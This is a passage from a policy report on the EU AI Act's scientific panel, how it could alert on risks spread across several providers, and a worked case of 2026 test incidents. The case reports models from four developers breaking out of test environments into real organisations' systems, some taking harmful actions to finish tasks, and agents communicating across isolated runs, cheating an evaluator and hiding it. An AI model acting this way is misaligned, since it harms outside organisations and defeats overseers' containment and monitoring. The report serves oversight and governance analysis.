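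An alert alone does not make a provider liable to a fine. A provider can be fined only if it has broken the Act, failed to answer a request properly, refused access for an evaluation or ignored a measure under Article 93. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million, while the maximum for any company with a turnover below €500 million is €15 million. The 7% maximum given in some press reports applies to AI practices that the Act bans.

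A provider has at least 21 days to respond in writing to the Commission's preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. The five years start again each time the Commission requests information or access, invites the provider to a structured dialogue or opens proceedings, normally up to a total of ten years.

Those long limits are useful when a pattern takes years to emerge. If the Commission questions A in 2027 and does not notice the connection with B until 2030, it can still act against both. It can also reopen a closed case if the model's systemic risks change significantly, which might happen when another company's new model interacts badly with it.

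### When each provider contributes only a little

EU law requires a measure to be proportionate, meaning that it must be capable of achieving its aim, go no further than necessary and not impose an excessive burden for the benefit it brings. A provider responsible for a twelfth of a problem can object that a costly measure is disproportionate. The strength of that objection depends on how many other providers the measure covers.

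In the earlier example of the swamped consultation, officials can filter out 3,000 fake submissions and each of twelve models produces 400. Shutting down one model would still leave 4,400, more than officials can filter out, so the measure would fail at the first step.

If the Commission instead acts on all twelve models, each would have to produce no more than 250, a cut of 37.5%. If it could reach only eight, the other four would still produce 1,600, and the eight would have to come down to 175 each, a cut of 56%. With five, the cut would be 90%. With four or fewer, the remaining models would produce at least 3,200 by themselves, so no measure on the others would be enough.

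Acting on more providers can therefore make the burden on each one easier to justify. It also helps answer the complaint that the Commission has singled out one company while its competitors carry on as before.

The harder problem is the condition in Article 93 that an evaluation must raise a serious concern about systemic risk. A provider could say that an evaluation of its own model found only 400 fake submissions, which officials can easily handle. The Commission would have to answer that it may judge the concern by the models' combined effect, but no court has ruled on whether it can. Information requests do not have this problem. A question about how many submissions a model helped to write takes little work to answer, and the Commission cannot work out each model's share without asking.

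Shared causes and shared weaknesses are easier to deal with. If the same sentence can get weapons instructions out of five providers' models, each provider contributes a serious danger, and a fix is not disproportionate just because the other four have the same fault.

### Whether anyone outside would know

The rules do not require anyone to publish an alert, since alerts are not on the implementing regulation's list of what the secretariat must make public. The list does include the panel's opinions, but the argument that an alert is a kind of opinion looks weak because the regulation treats qualified alerts as a distinct procedure. The regulation's requirement that the panel work transparently gives the argument some support.

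The omission was probably deliberate. The Future of Life Institute had asked the Commission to publish alerts without naming the model or provider, along with a summary of how the AI Office decided to respond to each one. The final text includes neither proposal.

The regulation does not expressly prohibit the Commission from publishing an alert once it has removed the confidential parts. But a panel member who disclosed that an alert existed would risk dismissal if the Commission considered that fact confidential.

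### The case for an obligation to respond in public

There are good reasons to let the AI Office filter alerts in private. An alert can rest on only a reasonable suspicion, so publishing it could harm a company before anyone had checked the facts. A cross-provider alert could harm several companies at once, including some that the panel had named mainly for comparison. If the alert described a jailbreak, publishing it would also help attackers until every affected provider had fixed its model.

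The Office also has limited staff and has to set priorities. If officials had to defend every decision to close an alert publicly, they might spend their time on that instead of investigating new risks. Publicity might also make panel members more reluctant to vote for alerts, since some would support a private warning but not a public accusation.

One argument for a public response is that outsiders otherwise cannot tell whether the AI Office closed an alert because the evidence was poor, because it was short of staff, or because it wanted to stay on good terms with a company. The Future of Life Institute also argued that people and businesses should hear when the Commission plans to designate a model, because many other products depend on these models and their users may need time to prepare.

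Risks that span several providers are another reason to publicize alerts, because whoever has the missing evidence may not know it is needed. For example, the AI Office might close an alert about similar faults in two companies' models because the similarity could be a coincidence. A bank that has seen the same fault in a third company's model could change that assessment, but it has no reason to come forward if it never hears about the alert.

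Most arguments for secrecy are about names and timing, so they support delaying publication and leaving out details. They do little to justify withholding the AI Office's reasons from the panel, whose members are already bound by confidentiality. A better rule would require the AI Office to give its reasons to the panel and the AI Board whenever it closes an alert, and to publish a short summary once any security problem is fixed.

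Removing names would not always protect the companies. In the autumn of 2026, readers would have known which two companies an anonymized alert about models escaping their test environments referred to, because the Commission had already announced that it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic. Removing names would work better for a weakness found in eight or ten models. When few companies are involved, the Office would have to choose between a longer delay and a summary too vague to be of much use.

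The AI Office can start giving the panel its reasons without a change in the law. A duty to publish summaries would probably require the Commission to amend the implementing regulation, which the member states would have to approve.

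## A worked case: the 2026 containment breaches at several developers

During security tests in 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into outside organisations' systems without permission. A panel member could have made a reasonable case for an alert about one of OpenAI's models on 2 August, the first day the panel could issue one. The public did not learn that all four developers had a similar problem until 18 September, and an alert about that pattern would have been much harder to write. No alert is publicly known, but the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information.

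### What the developers disclosed

The largest known breach happened in July, during an internal OpenAI test of its models' hacking ability. The models broke out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never intended to release. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure what they could do. ECO put the number of agents involved at more than 700.

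The news led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models had got into real systems belonging to three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were online. One model published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

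On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had broken into a real website during an outside company's test. The next day, Meta confirmed that a Muse Spark model had exploited a weakness in another company's systems, as Gold (2026) reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. On 18 September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems in May. According to Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, which relays a Guardian report, Google had not announced this because the model had done the companies no damage. Google said the model stopped in all three cases.

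OpenAI's August statement also covered a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that had deliberately given the models internet access. The Institute found 19 events in which models exceeded the test's limits. GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two, and another developer's models for the rest. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, identifies Anthropic's Mythos 5 as a model that acted against real targets in the Institute's test. In one of its two events, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access credential that the other developer's agent had left exposed. This was a small example of interaction between providers' models, which a test of either model alone would not have revealed.

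### How much the shared contractor explains

Irregular, an Israeli start-up that tests models' hacking abilities, is connected to breaches at all four developers. Anthropic named it as the partner in the first three incidents and attributed the fourth to the same partner. OpenAI and Meta named it in August, and Google's three breaches also happened in Irregular's tests. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular confirmed the four companies' disclosures were part of one issue and said it had told the developers concerned in late July.

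Anthropic appears to have found the problem first. It notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later.

The Hugging Face breach had a different cause. It occurred in a test that OpenAI ran internally, and OpenAI describes it as separate from the breach in Irregular's test, although Antena 3 links it to Irregular. The UK Institute's test was also separate.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the issue to a single test scenario, whose fictional company happened to share a name with a real website. In a few runs, models attacked the real website. Irregular said such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. It also argued that the incident revealed nothing notable about any particular model, because the website was so poorly protected that most leading models could easily have broken into it. The Blaze's *This team accidentally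 let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) dates Irregular's account to 14 August.

The single scenario cannot explain everything the developers reported. Anthropic's first three incidents each involved a different scenario, and the shared name played a decisive role in only one of them and in only one of Google's three breaches. The unintended internet connection is a more likely common cause. More than four developers could have been affected, since Irregular declined to tell Martin in August whether other clients had had the same problem.

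The contractor's mistake also does not explain why the models behaved as they did. Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure to make the model behave as its developer intends. It changed its mind after a longer investigation found that its models had tended to explain away signs that their targets were real, and had been willing to cause harm to finish a task. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic cautioned that simulation results may not carry over to the real world.

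The models also reacted differently to the same opportunity. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company and continued, whereas Google says that Gemini stopped at that point. Fixing Irregular's network settings therefore removes one opportunity without changing the models, and the UK Institute's test suggests that models can behave similarly when given another.

The scenario with the shared name could be especially useful to the panel, because models from at least three developers made the same mistake in it. Comparing the logs would show how each company's model behaved in nearly the same situation, though the safeguards and instructions may have differed. Each developer can presumably see only its own logs, but Irregular probably has all of them.

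### What a panel member could have known, and when

The table covers only public information. The AI Office knew some of it before it became public because, as Reuters reported, OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the Commission.

| Date in 2026 | What became public | Reason to suspect a risk in one model? | Pattern across providers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face | Yes, GPT-5.6 Sol | No |
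| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three incidents in Irregular's tests | Yes, also Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 | Weak: two developers, different causes |
| 2 August | The panel's power to issue alerts begins | Yes, the same three models | Still weak |
| 4 August | OpenAI discloses a breach in Irregular's test and two events in the UK Institute's test | Yes, with stronger evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes: two developers with the same contractor |
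| 5 August | Meta confirms a breach in Irregular's test | Some, about Muse Spark | Yes: three developers |
| 14 August | Irregular publishes its account | Little change | Little change: it refers to "a few" customers |
| 18 September | Google confirms three breaches, and Irregular connects all four developers | Weak for Gemini, if it stopped as Google says | Yes: four developers |

A member therefore had reason to suspect a single model before the panel could act. All the Hugging Face events took place before 2 August, but this would not have ruled out an alert, because the legal ground concerns the risk a model poses, and past behaviour can be evidence of that risk.

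After Anthropic's disclosure, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". That was fair at the time, because one company's models had broken out of a closed environment and the other's had used a connection that was already open. It was no longer fair after 4 August, when OpenAI named Irregular and mentioned related incidents at other developers.

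The public then waited more than six weeks to hear about Google, although Irregular says it had told the developers in July. It is unclear whether Google had told the Commission in the meantime. The AI Office could not rely on incident reports to fill such gaps. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission admitted it had never received a required report from OpenAI about an incident in May, in which models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library.

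### Two hypothetical alerts

The alerts outlined below are inventions. The first uses what was public on 2 August, and the second what was public on 18 September.

| Content | Hypothetical alert about GPT-5.6 Sol | Hypothetical alert about four developers |
|---|---|---|
| Legal ground | A concrete identifiable risk at Union level | The same ground, for each model named |
| Points of contact | OpenAI | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google |
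| Facts | Together with an unreleased prototype, the model left an internal test and got into Hugging Face's systems | Models from all four developers got into real systems after one contractor's test environment gave them internet access |
| Reasons | The model attacked outsiders to complete a narrow task, and could do so again where its safeguards are weak or missing | Several companies' models attacked outsiders when they had the chance, so a mistake by another tester or customer could have the same result |
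| Other relevant information | OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for the test, and has not explained which model did what | The UK Institute's findings, the models' different reactions, and the conflict between Irregular's and Anthropic's accounts |

#### The alert about GPT-5.6 Sol

This alert is short and rests mainly on the provider's admissions. It would probably also satisfy the stricter reading of the law, under which a concrete risk must be systemic too. The Commission listed "loss of control" among the systemic risks its new rules cover, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*.

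One of OpenAI's three good replies would be to blame the prototype, which is no longer in use and may fall outside the Act. OpenAI later found that the prototype had the broadest confirmed role. The panel could have strengthened its case by waiting two days for the UK Institute's findings, which concerned only GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI could also point out that the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol has safeguards that the tested version lacked. This is a serious objection, since the alert has to concern a risk the model really poses. The panel could answer that safeguards sometimes fail, and that it needs only a reason to suspect a risk. Panel members' own tests of the public version would help.

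The third reply is that Hugging Face's problems are not a risk "at Union level". Many European developers use the platform, so a serious compromise could affect them. But in November the Commission was still asking which incidents had happened in Europe, so a panel member writing in August could only have called the risk to the EU plausible.

#### The alert about four developers

The four providers' points of contact are easy to find, but the models are much harder to name. Only Anthropic listed all the models involved in its incidents. OpenAI did not say which of its models broke into the website in Irregular's test, and Google referred only to Gemini, a name that covers many models. Hindustan Times' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company during security testing* identifies Meta's model as Muse Spark 1.1, citing unnamed sources. On the named-contribution reading of Article 90, the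 panel would have to ask for this information before it could finish the alert.

Some of the models were not on the market. One of Anthropic's was an internal research model, and another was an early version of a model the company later released. The panel could use the early version as evidence about the released one, but could mention the research model only as background.

The public evidence is also very uneven. Anthropic published the number of runs it searched, a description of each incident and one transcript. Google's public account is only a few sentences long, and Meta promised a full account once it had all the facts. An alert based on this material would be strongest against the company that had been most open. If the AI Office then pursued Anthropic and closed the matter for Google, other developers could conclude that disclosing less would protect them. To avoid this, the panel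 could ask the Office to put the same basic questions to all four companies.

Irregular does not appear to be a provider, so the AI Office probably has no power over it under Articles 91 to 93. The Office could ask each developer for its contract with Irregular, the agreed network settings and the warnings the developer received in July. The four developers' answers might be enough to reconstruct the mistake, but they would not reveal clients that the Office did not know about. To find those, the Office would have to ask every major provider whether it had used Irregular. The August requests covered outside testing, so they may already have produced a list of Irregular's clients.

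Irregular also says that it has fixed the problem. If the alert described the risk as "Irregular's machines are connected to the internet", the AI Office could reasonably close the alert. The panel would have to argue that similar mistakes are likely elsewhere and that several companies' models would respond badly to them. Anthropic's second investigation supports that argument for Anthropic's models, but there is little public evidence about Meta's and Google's.

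Separate alerts with a shared annex would therefore work better here than a single alert. The panel could immediately send strong alerts about OpenAI and Anthropic and attach what it knew about Meta and Google. It could add alerts about those two if their answers justified them.

### The vote and the earliest decisions

The table applies the AI Office's two-week limit to both alerts. It gives the earliest dates the rules would allow, and later dates that assume the panel takes two weeks to draft the alert and vote.

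| Alert | Evidence and power both available | Decision due if the panel votes that day | Decision due if the panel takes two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 August | 16 August | 30 August |
| Three developers, without Google | 5 August | 19 August | 2 September |
| Four developers | 18 September | 2 October | 16 October |

Nobody could realistically have met the earliest dates, because 2 August was a Sunday and even two weeks would be quick for a new panel in mid-August.

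Conflicts of interest could make the four-developer alert much harder to pass. If six different members had ties to each developer and all of them abstained, the joint alert would need 31 votes from the remaining 36 members, or 86%, while the alert about OpenAI would need 31 from 54, or 57%. These numbers are invented, and fewer members would abstain if some had ties to several of the companies.

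If the panel had adopted the OpenAI alert, the AI Office would probably have sent the company questions. Sending questions is an easy first step, and the Office later sent similar requests without an alert.

The Office might well have split the four-developer alert, questioning OpenAI and Anthropic while asking the panel which Gemini model it meant. If the panel had adopted the alert on 2 October, received that question on 12 October and taken two weeks to answer, the Office's decision would have been due two weeks after the answer, on 9 November. If only Google had the answer and the panel could not get it, the period for the decision might never have started.

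### What happened without an alert

The AI Office sent its first safety requests in late August. Its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic became public on 9 October, and more specific ones followed on 6 November. The panel's contributions came after its October meeting, according to the European Commission.

An alert about GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore have produced a decision about six weeks before 9 October, even if the panel had taken two weeks to adopt the alert. The gain from the four-developer alert is less certain. A decision on 16 October would have come three weeks before the November questions, but a single request for clarification could have taken up those three weeks.

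The larger difference is in which companies had to answer. The known questions about the breaches went only to OpenAI and Anthropic, and an alert naming Meta and Google would have obliged the AI Office to consider whether to act on those two companies as well.

Neither an alert nor a contribution to a list of questions would have guaranteed a remedy. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can claim to have fixed the problem or switched to another model. He thought it more important to work out which powers could prevent the next incident, and suggested clarifying whether the Office could require limits on internet access. Of the two routes, only an alert would have let the panel ask for that directly.

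### Whether an alert was unnecessary or too difficult

One explanation for the lack of an alert is that members did not need one. By late August, the AI Office knew about the main incidents and was already using its powers. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, says the Office sent its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Officials therefore did not need a panel vote to persuade them, and members could get their questions asked after one meeting, without writing an alert or finding 31 supporters.

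The other explanation is that the procedure discouraged members, because drafting was unpaid, there were no public rules and access to the companies' evidence was limited. The panel was also only two months old when its power began, and in late November it was still deciding the scope of its initial work on loss of control. Lack of concern is a less likely reason, since one member, Yoshua Bengio, spoke publicly about the Hugging Face breach in September as co-chair of a separate UN panel, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*.

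Both explanations are probably partly right. By October, informal advice was a reasonable substitute for an alert about OpenAI. It is a poor explanation for the lack of an alert in August, because the panel's known contributions began only after a meeting that the commissioner called in October. It also does not explain why nobody used an alert to raise the pattern across four developers, since the known questions did not cover two of them. The difficulty of writing such an alert seems a better explanation for that. Doubts about whether the Act covers models in testing may have discouraged members in every case.

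The panel's internal records would help settle the matter. If a member circulated a draft alert in August and dropped it after the AI Office promised to ask the same questions, informal advice did replace an alert. If the member dropped it because nobody had time to work on it or the Commission would not appoint a rapporteur, the procedure prevented the alert. If there are no drafts at all, either explanation is possible, and someone would have to ask the members why they never started one.

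It would also help to know what the AI Office told members before October, and what it did with their suggestions. If members knew about the August requests and were content with them, they had little reason to act. If they asked the Office to question Google and Meta too, and it refused, they had a good reason to issue an alert, and their silence would need another explanation.

A future case could provide a clearer test. Suppose that panel members see good evidence of a risk, the AI Office has not acted on it, and informal advice has failed. If the panel then issued an alert, that would suggest it held back in 2026 because an alert was not needed. If it still issued none, obstacles in the procedure would be the more likely reason.

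## Other ways for the panel to warn of a risk that no single model causes

If a risk does not fit an alert, panel members can write an opinion, ask for a public hearing, advise on how to test or classify models, or propose the subject for future work. Most of these options can cover the whole ecosystem without naming a model, so they suit risks that come from interaction and accumulation better than an alert does. But the AI Office does not have to respond to any of them.

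The table compares these other ways with a qualified alert. It is based mainly on the European Commission's 2025 implementing regulation, but the last row comes from the Commission's account of the panel's meeting on 23 November 2026.

| Channel | Who can start it | Must the AI Office respond? | How fast | Does the public see it? | Can it cover the whole ecosystem? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert | Any member can start a draft, but 31 of 60 must vote for it | Yes, by acting or closing it | Two weeks once the alert is complete | Not necessarily | Probably only through named models |
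| Opinion or recommendation | Members or the AI Office | No | No deadline | Yes, unless confidential | Yes |
| Thematic hearing | Three members, if the chair agrees | No | No deadline | Yes, the participants and conclusions | Yes |
| Advice on evaluation methods | Members or the AI Office | No | No deadline | Yes, if it is an opinion or recommendation | Yes |
| Advice on classification | Members or the AI Office | No | No deadline | Yes, if it is an opinion or recommendation | Only partly |
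| Topic for future work | Any member | No, but it has offered to discuss topics | No deadline | Not necessarily | Yes |

The drafters clearly expected more to follow from an alert, since the European Commission's *Recital 163* describes alerts as warnings that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations".

### Opinions and recommendations

The panel's legal task is broad enough for it to give an opinion on the whole AI ecosystem. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the panel's task under Article 68(3) is to support enforcement for general-purpose AI models and systems, "in particular" through a list of activities that includes alerts. That wording suggests that the panel can also help in ways not listed. The word "systems" covers the agents and other products that companies build on models.

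In the earlier example of the swamped consultation, the panel would have to explain in an alert why 400 fake submissions make any one model a risk. In an opinion, it could start from the total of 4,800 and recommend that every large provider measure its own share, and that governments check whether submissions come from real people. The AI Office has no power over government departments that run consultations, but they can read the opinion and act on it.

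Members can start an opinion on their own initiative, although, as with an alert, they would probably not be paid for the work. The implementing regulation sets no majority for opinions, so the panel's rules of procedure could let one pass with fewer than 31 votes. Opinions would then be easier to adopt, but one that only 15 members supported would carry less weight.

A published opinion should have some influence on the companies, because signatories to the Code of Practice must take account of relevant information that the panel publishes. One opinion could reach all the signatories without a decision by the AI Office, though they would not have to follow the panel's advice.

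The duty to publish opinions has an exception for the "strategic interests of the Union", which could be broad. If an opinion showed that most European hospitals relied on two foreign companies' models with the same weakness, officials could argue that publishing it would show attackers where to strike. The regulation does not define strategic interests or give the panel a way to challenge the secretariat's decision not to publish. Panel members could reduce the problem by putting sensitive details in an annex, so the secretariat could still publish the rest.

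An opinion is a poor first step if members have found a jailbreak that currently works on several models. They should send an alert privately, wait for the providers to fix the weakness, and then publish what they learned about its cause. Members may also be tempted to use opinions as an easy substitute for alerts. A member who can name the models and has 31 supporters would do better to send an alert, because it at least obliges the AI Office to make a decision.

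### Publishing the conclusions of a hearing

The panel can use a thematic hearing to warn of a risk as well as to gather evidence. If a contractor's mistake had affected several providers, the panel could invite testing firms to explain how they separate their test machines from the internet. Every testing firm, including those the panel had never heard of, could then learn about the mistake from the published conclusions.

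The main weakness of these conclusions as a warning is that the regulation does not specify who writes them or whether the panel votes on them. A company that disagreed with them could say they reflected the views of only a few members.

### Tests that mix several providers' models

The panel's tasks include helping to develop methods for evaluating models. As part of this work, members could recommend testing several providers' models together, which the Code of Practice does not require.

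The main difficulty is the number of combinations to test. Five providers with one model each give ten pairs of different models. Evaluators would also want to pair each model with a copy of itself, to see whether mixing providers makes any difference, which brings the total to 15. Counting copies in the same way, there are 35 groups of three. With ten providers, there would be 55 pairs and 220 groups of three.

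In the pricing experiment described earlier, each run took two to three days, and the researchers ran each condition ten times. At that rate, testing all 15 pairs would take 300 to 450 days one run at a time, or 20 to 30 days with 15 runs at once. The panel could therefore be most useful by advising which combinations to test first. Models that customers already use together would be a sensible start.

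Laboratory tests would still miss combinations that nobody thought to try. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's research agenda, *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), treats "AI ecosystem monitoring" as separate from evaluating individual systems. The panel could similarly recommend that the AI Office track how agents behave in real markets, in addition to testing them.

### Advice on which models belong in the stricter class

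The panel also advises on which models belong in the class with stricter duties. It could suggest that the Commission give more weight to how many other companies' models or products depend on a given model. If a dozen firms had built their models on the same downloadable one, a weakness in it could spread to all twelve. Stricter duties might lead the provider to find the weakness in the original model.

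This would help with some shared causes and shared weaknesses, but it would do little about accumulation across a dozen modest models.

### Proposing a topic for future work

Members could also respond to the AI Office's invitation of 23 November to suggest topics. None of the five areas that the European Commission lists for the panel's initial work specifically covers risks that span several providers. A member could propose these risks as a sixth area or as a question within the existing ones. Interaction between agents would fit under loss of control, and the swamped consultation would fit under the area that covers manipulation and socio-technical risks.

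This looks like the weakest channel, but it could produce the most evidence. Work that the AI Office formally requests is paid and can come with a rapporteur, which gives members a way to obtain confidential documents that they may lack when they write an opinion on their own. But the AI Office decides which topics to take up and does not have to explain why it turned one down.

National authorities offer a similar route for risks that show up in products. Under the implementing regulation, an authority that supervises AI systems can ask for the panel's help, for example if it notices strange prices in online shops. The AI Office has two weeks to assess a complete request. If the Office approves the request, the Commission must appoint a rapporteur and two contributors. Panel members cannot start this procedure themselves.

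### The UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach

The United Nations has its own scientific panel on AI, with 40 members appointed by the General Assembly and no enforcement powers. On 21 September 2026, two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, the panel published a brief on the incident. The brief is a good example of what experts can achieve with a public warning alone.

The UN panel did not need confidential access. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* drew on disclosures by both companies, an investigation by the research organisation METR, and wider research. It covers OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests between May and July, when agents communicated across runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps.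 About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026).

The brief distinguishes two kinds of failure. If an AI system makes a mistake because it lacks knowledge, a more capable system should do better. But if a system pursues a goal that conflicts with what its user wants, greater capability can make the problem worse. The panel put the Hugging Face breach in the second group. It also found failures "in several layers at once: network isolation, credential handling, monitoring, and response", as quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*.

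The UN panel found that when an AI system fails, the effects can spread to other companies and other countries. Its second finding was that each company or government sees too few of the incidents to spot all the new patterns by itself. It also concluded that the main challenge for governance is shifting from models to agents, and suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

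The main evidence for these findings was an incident at one developer, OpenAI. The breach crossed into another company, so it supports the first finding well. It supports the second less well, because that finding depends on comparing incidents at several developers. The four developers connected to Irregular would have been a better test of the second finding, but the public had learned of Google's involvement only three days before the brief came out.

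The UN panel made no recommendations because its mandate is to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). In other respects, it is freer than the EU's panel. Its secretariat does not direct its scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve its findings. The EU's panel needs its secretariat's agreement to adopt rules of procedure and relies on the secretariat to publish its opinions.

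#### What followed

UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the brief the same day and encouraged AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the panel, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). Also that day, 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human control. The declaration pointed to the need for an independent supervisory body, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. It is very unlikely to have been a response to the brief, since both came out on the same day, but both added to the pressure on governments.

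On 23 November, Guterres asked governments to set up a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, by the following year (The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026)). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should use the UN panel to cooperate, including on common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). The brief will also inform a UN meeting on AI governance in New York in May 2027.

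The brief got attention from the head of the UN within hours, but it did not oblige OpenAI to answer a question or change a model. An alert, by contrast, can lead to binding demands on a company, but the public may never know that it existed.

Yoshua Bengio, who sits on both the UN and EU panels, can bring the UN panel's published findings to the EU panel and propose that it apply them to particular models, but he cannot share the EU panel's confidential information with the UN panel.

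### Proposals to widen the panel's role

Few people appear to have published detailed proposals for changing the panel, which by late November 2026 had been able to issue alerts for less than four months. Others have made general suggestions or proposed changes to related rules.

- Jimmy Farrell, of the think tank Pour Demain, recommended strengthening the panel, the Advisory Forum and third-party evaluations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. As summarised there, the recommendation does not specify any new powers.
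- The Future of Life Institute's own 2024 proposal, that the Commission publish anonymised alerts with a summary of its response, comes closest to a duty to answer publicly.
- *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) discusses amending Article 51 so that the Commission could put specialised models, such as ones used in biology, in the stricter class. The paper acknowledges that this would take a lengthy legislative process. It would also still mean judging one model at a time.
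- Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece, calls for a common international record of agents' failures and near misses. It does not discuss the EU panel.

Two more specific reforms would help with cross-provider risks: standing access to incident reports and a separate kind of alert for ecosystem risks. No one seems to have published a proposal for either.

#### Standing access to incident reports

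With standing access, members could look for patterns without first persuading the AI Office to approve a request. But the risk of leaks would grow with sixty readers instead of three. Any access would also have to exclude whistleblowers' messages, because the AI Office lets whistleblowers remain anonymous (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026).

Workload is another problem, because someone has to read all the reports and their updates. The Commission would also reduce legal certainty if it opened old reports to people the companies had not expected to see them. A clear rule that applied only to new reports would avoid this.

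A short standard record might be enough. The Eurasia Review piece suggests that each record cover the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how the operators contained it, and the effects. The panel would also need a field for who set up and ran the test. Without it, members could read about similar breaches at four companies without learning that the companies had used the same contractor.

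#### A separate alert for ecosystem risks

A new kind of alert could let the panel describe a combined harm without naming each model responsible. It would remove most of the doubts about Article 90's scope. It would also ease confidentiality concerns because the panel would not have to identify a company.

The strongest objection is legal uncertainty, because providers could not tell from such an alert what they had to answer for. A new alert without new powers might only postpone the problem until the AI Office had to justify a measure against a particular provider. The workload could also be heavy, since one vague alert might lead to questions for every major provider. The Parliament and Council would probably have to amend the Act, because the Commission's implementing regulation cannot add a new ground to Article 90.

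As a more modest reform, the AI Office could promise to reply publicly to any opinion that a majority of the panel adopts. This would not require a change in the law. The majority requirement would limit the extra work, and the Office could leave confidential details out of its replies. The panel could then raise ecosystem risks and get an answer, although the Office could still decline to act.

### Whether the Act is already well equipped

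When enforcement began in August 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's tech commissioner, defended the AI Act, saying that "Europe anticipated this development" and calling the law a "clear, risk-based and durable framework", Verdict reported. She has a good case where the AI Office can trace a risk to a provider and use its powers against that provider.

*The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI agents, correctly notes that the panel can raise concerns but has no independent power to compel access or require action on its findings. But if both the panel and the AI Office could issue orders, companies might face conflicting demands, and the panel's part-time experts would need lawyers and staff to defend their decisions in court.

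Many of the examples in Il Foglio's *How AI agents end up running amok (humans are to blame)* (2026) involve attackers who deliberately used agents. One was a North Korean group that ran models on its own machines, where no provider could read the instructions. The article describes European regulation as "perpetually lagging behind", but faster supervision of providers would do little about that group.

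The Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group take a position between Virkkunen and her critics. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, published on 16 November 2026, they argued that "traditional guard rails no longer suffice", but still wanted the EU to enforce the AI Act effectively and avoid weakening it. They also called for independent evaluations, incident reporting and learning from near misses, and for regulation to evolve with the technology. The AI Office could start on much of this under the current Act, for example by asking the panel to compare near misses at several companies.
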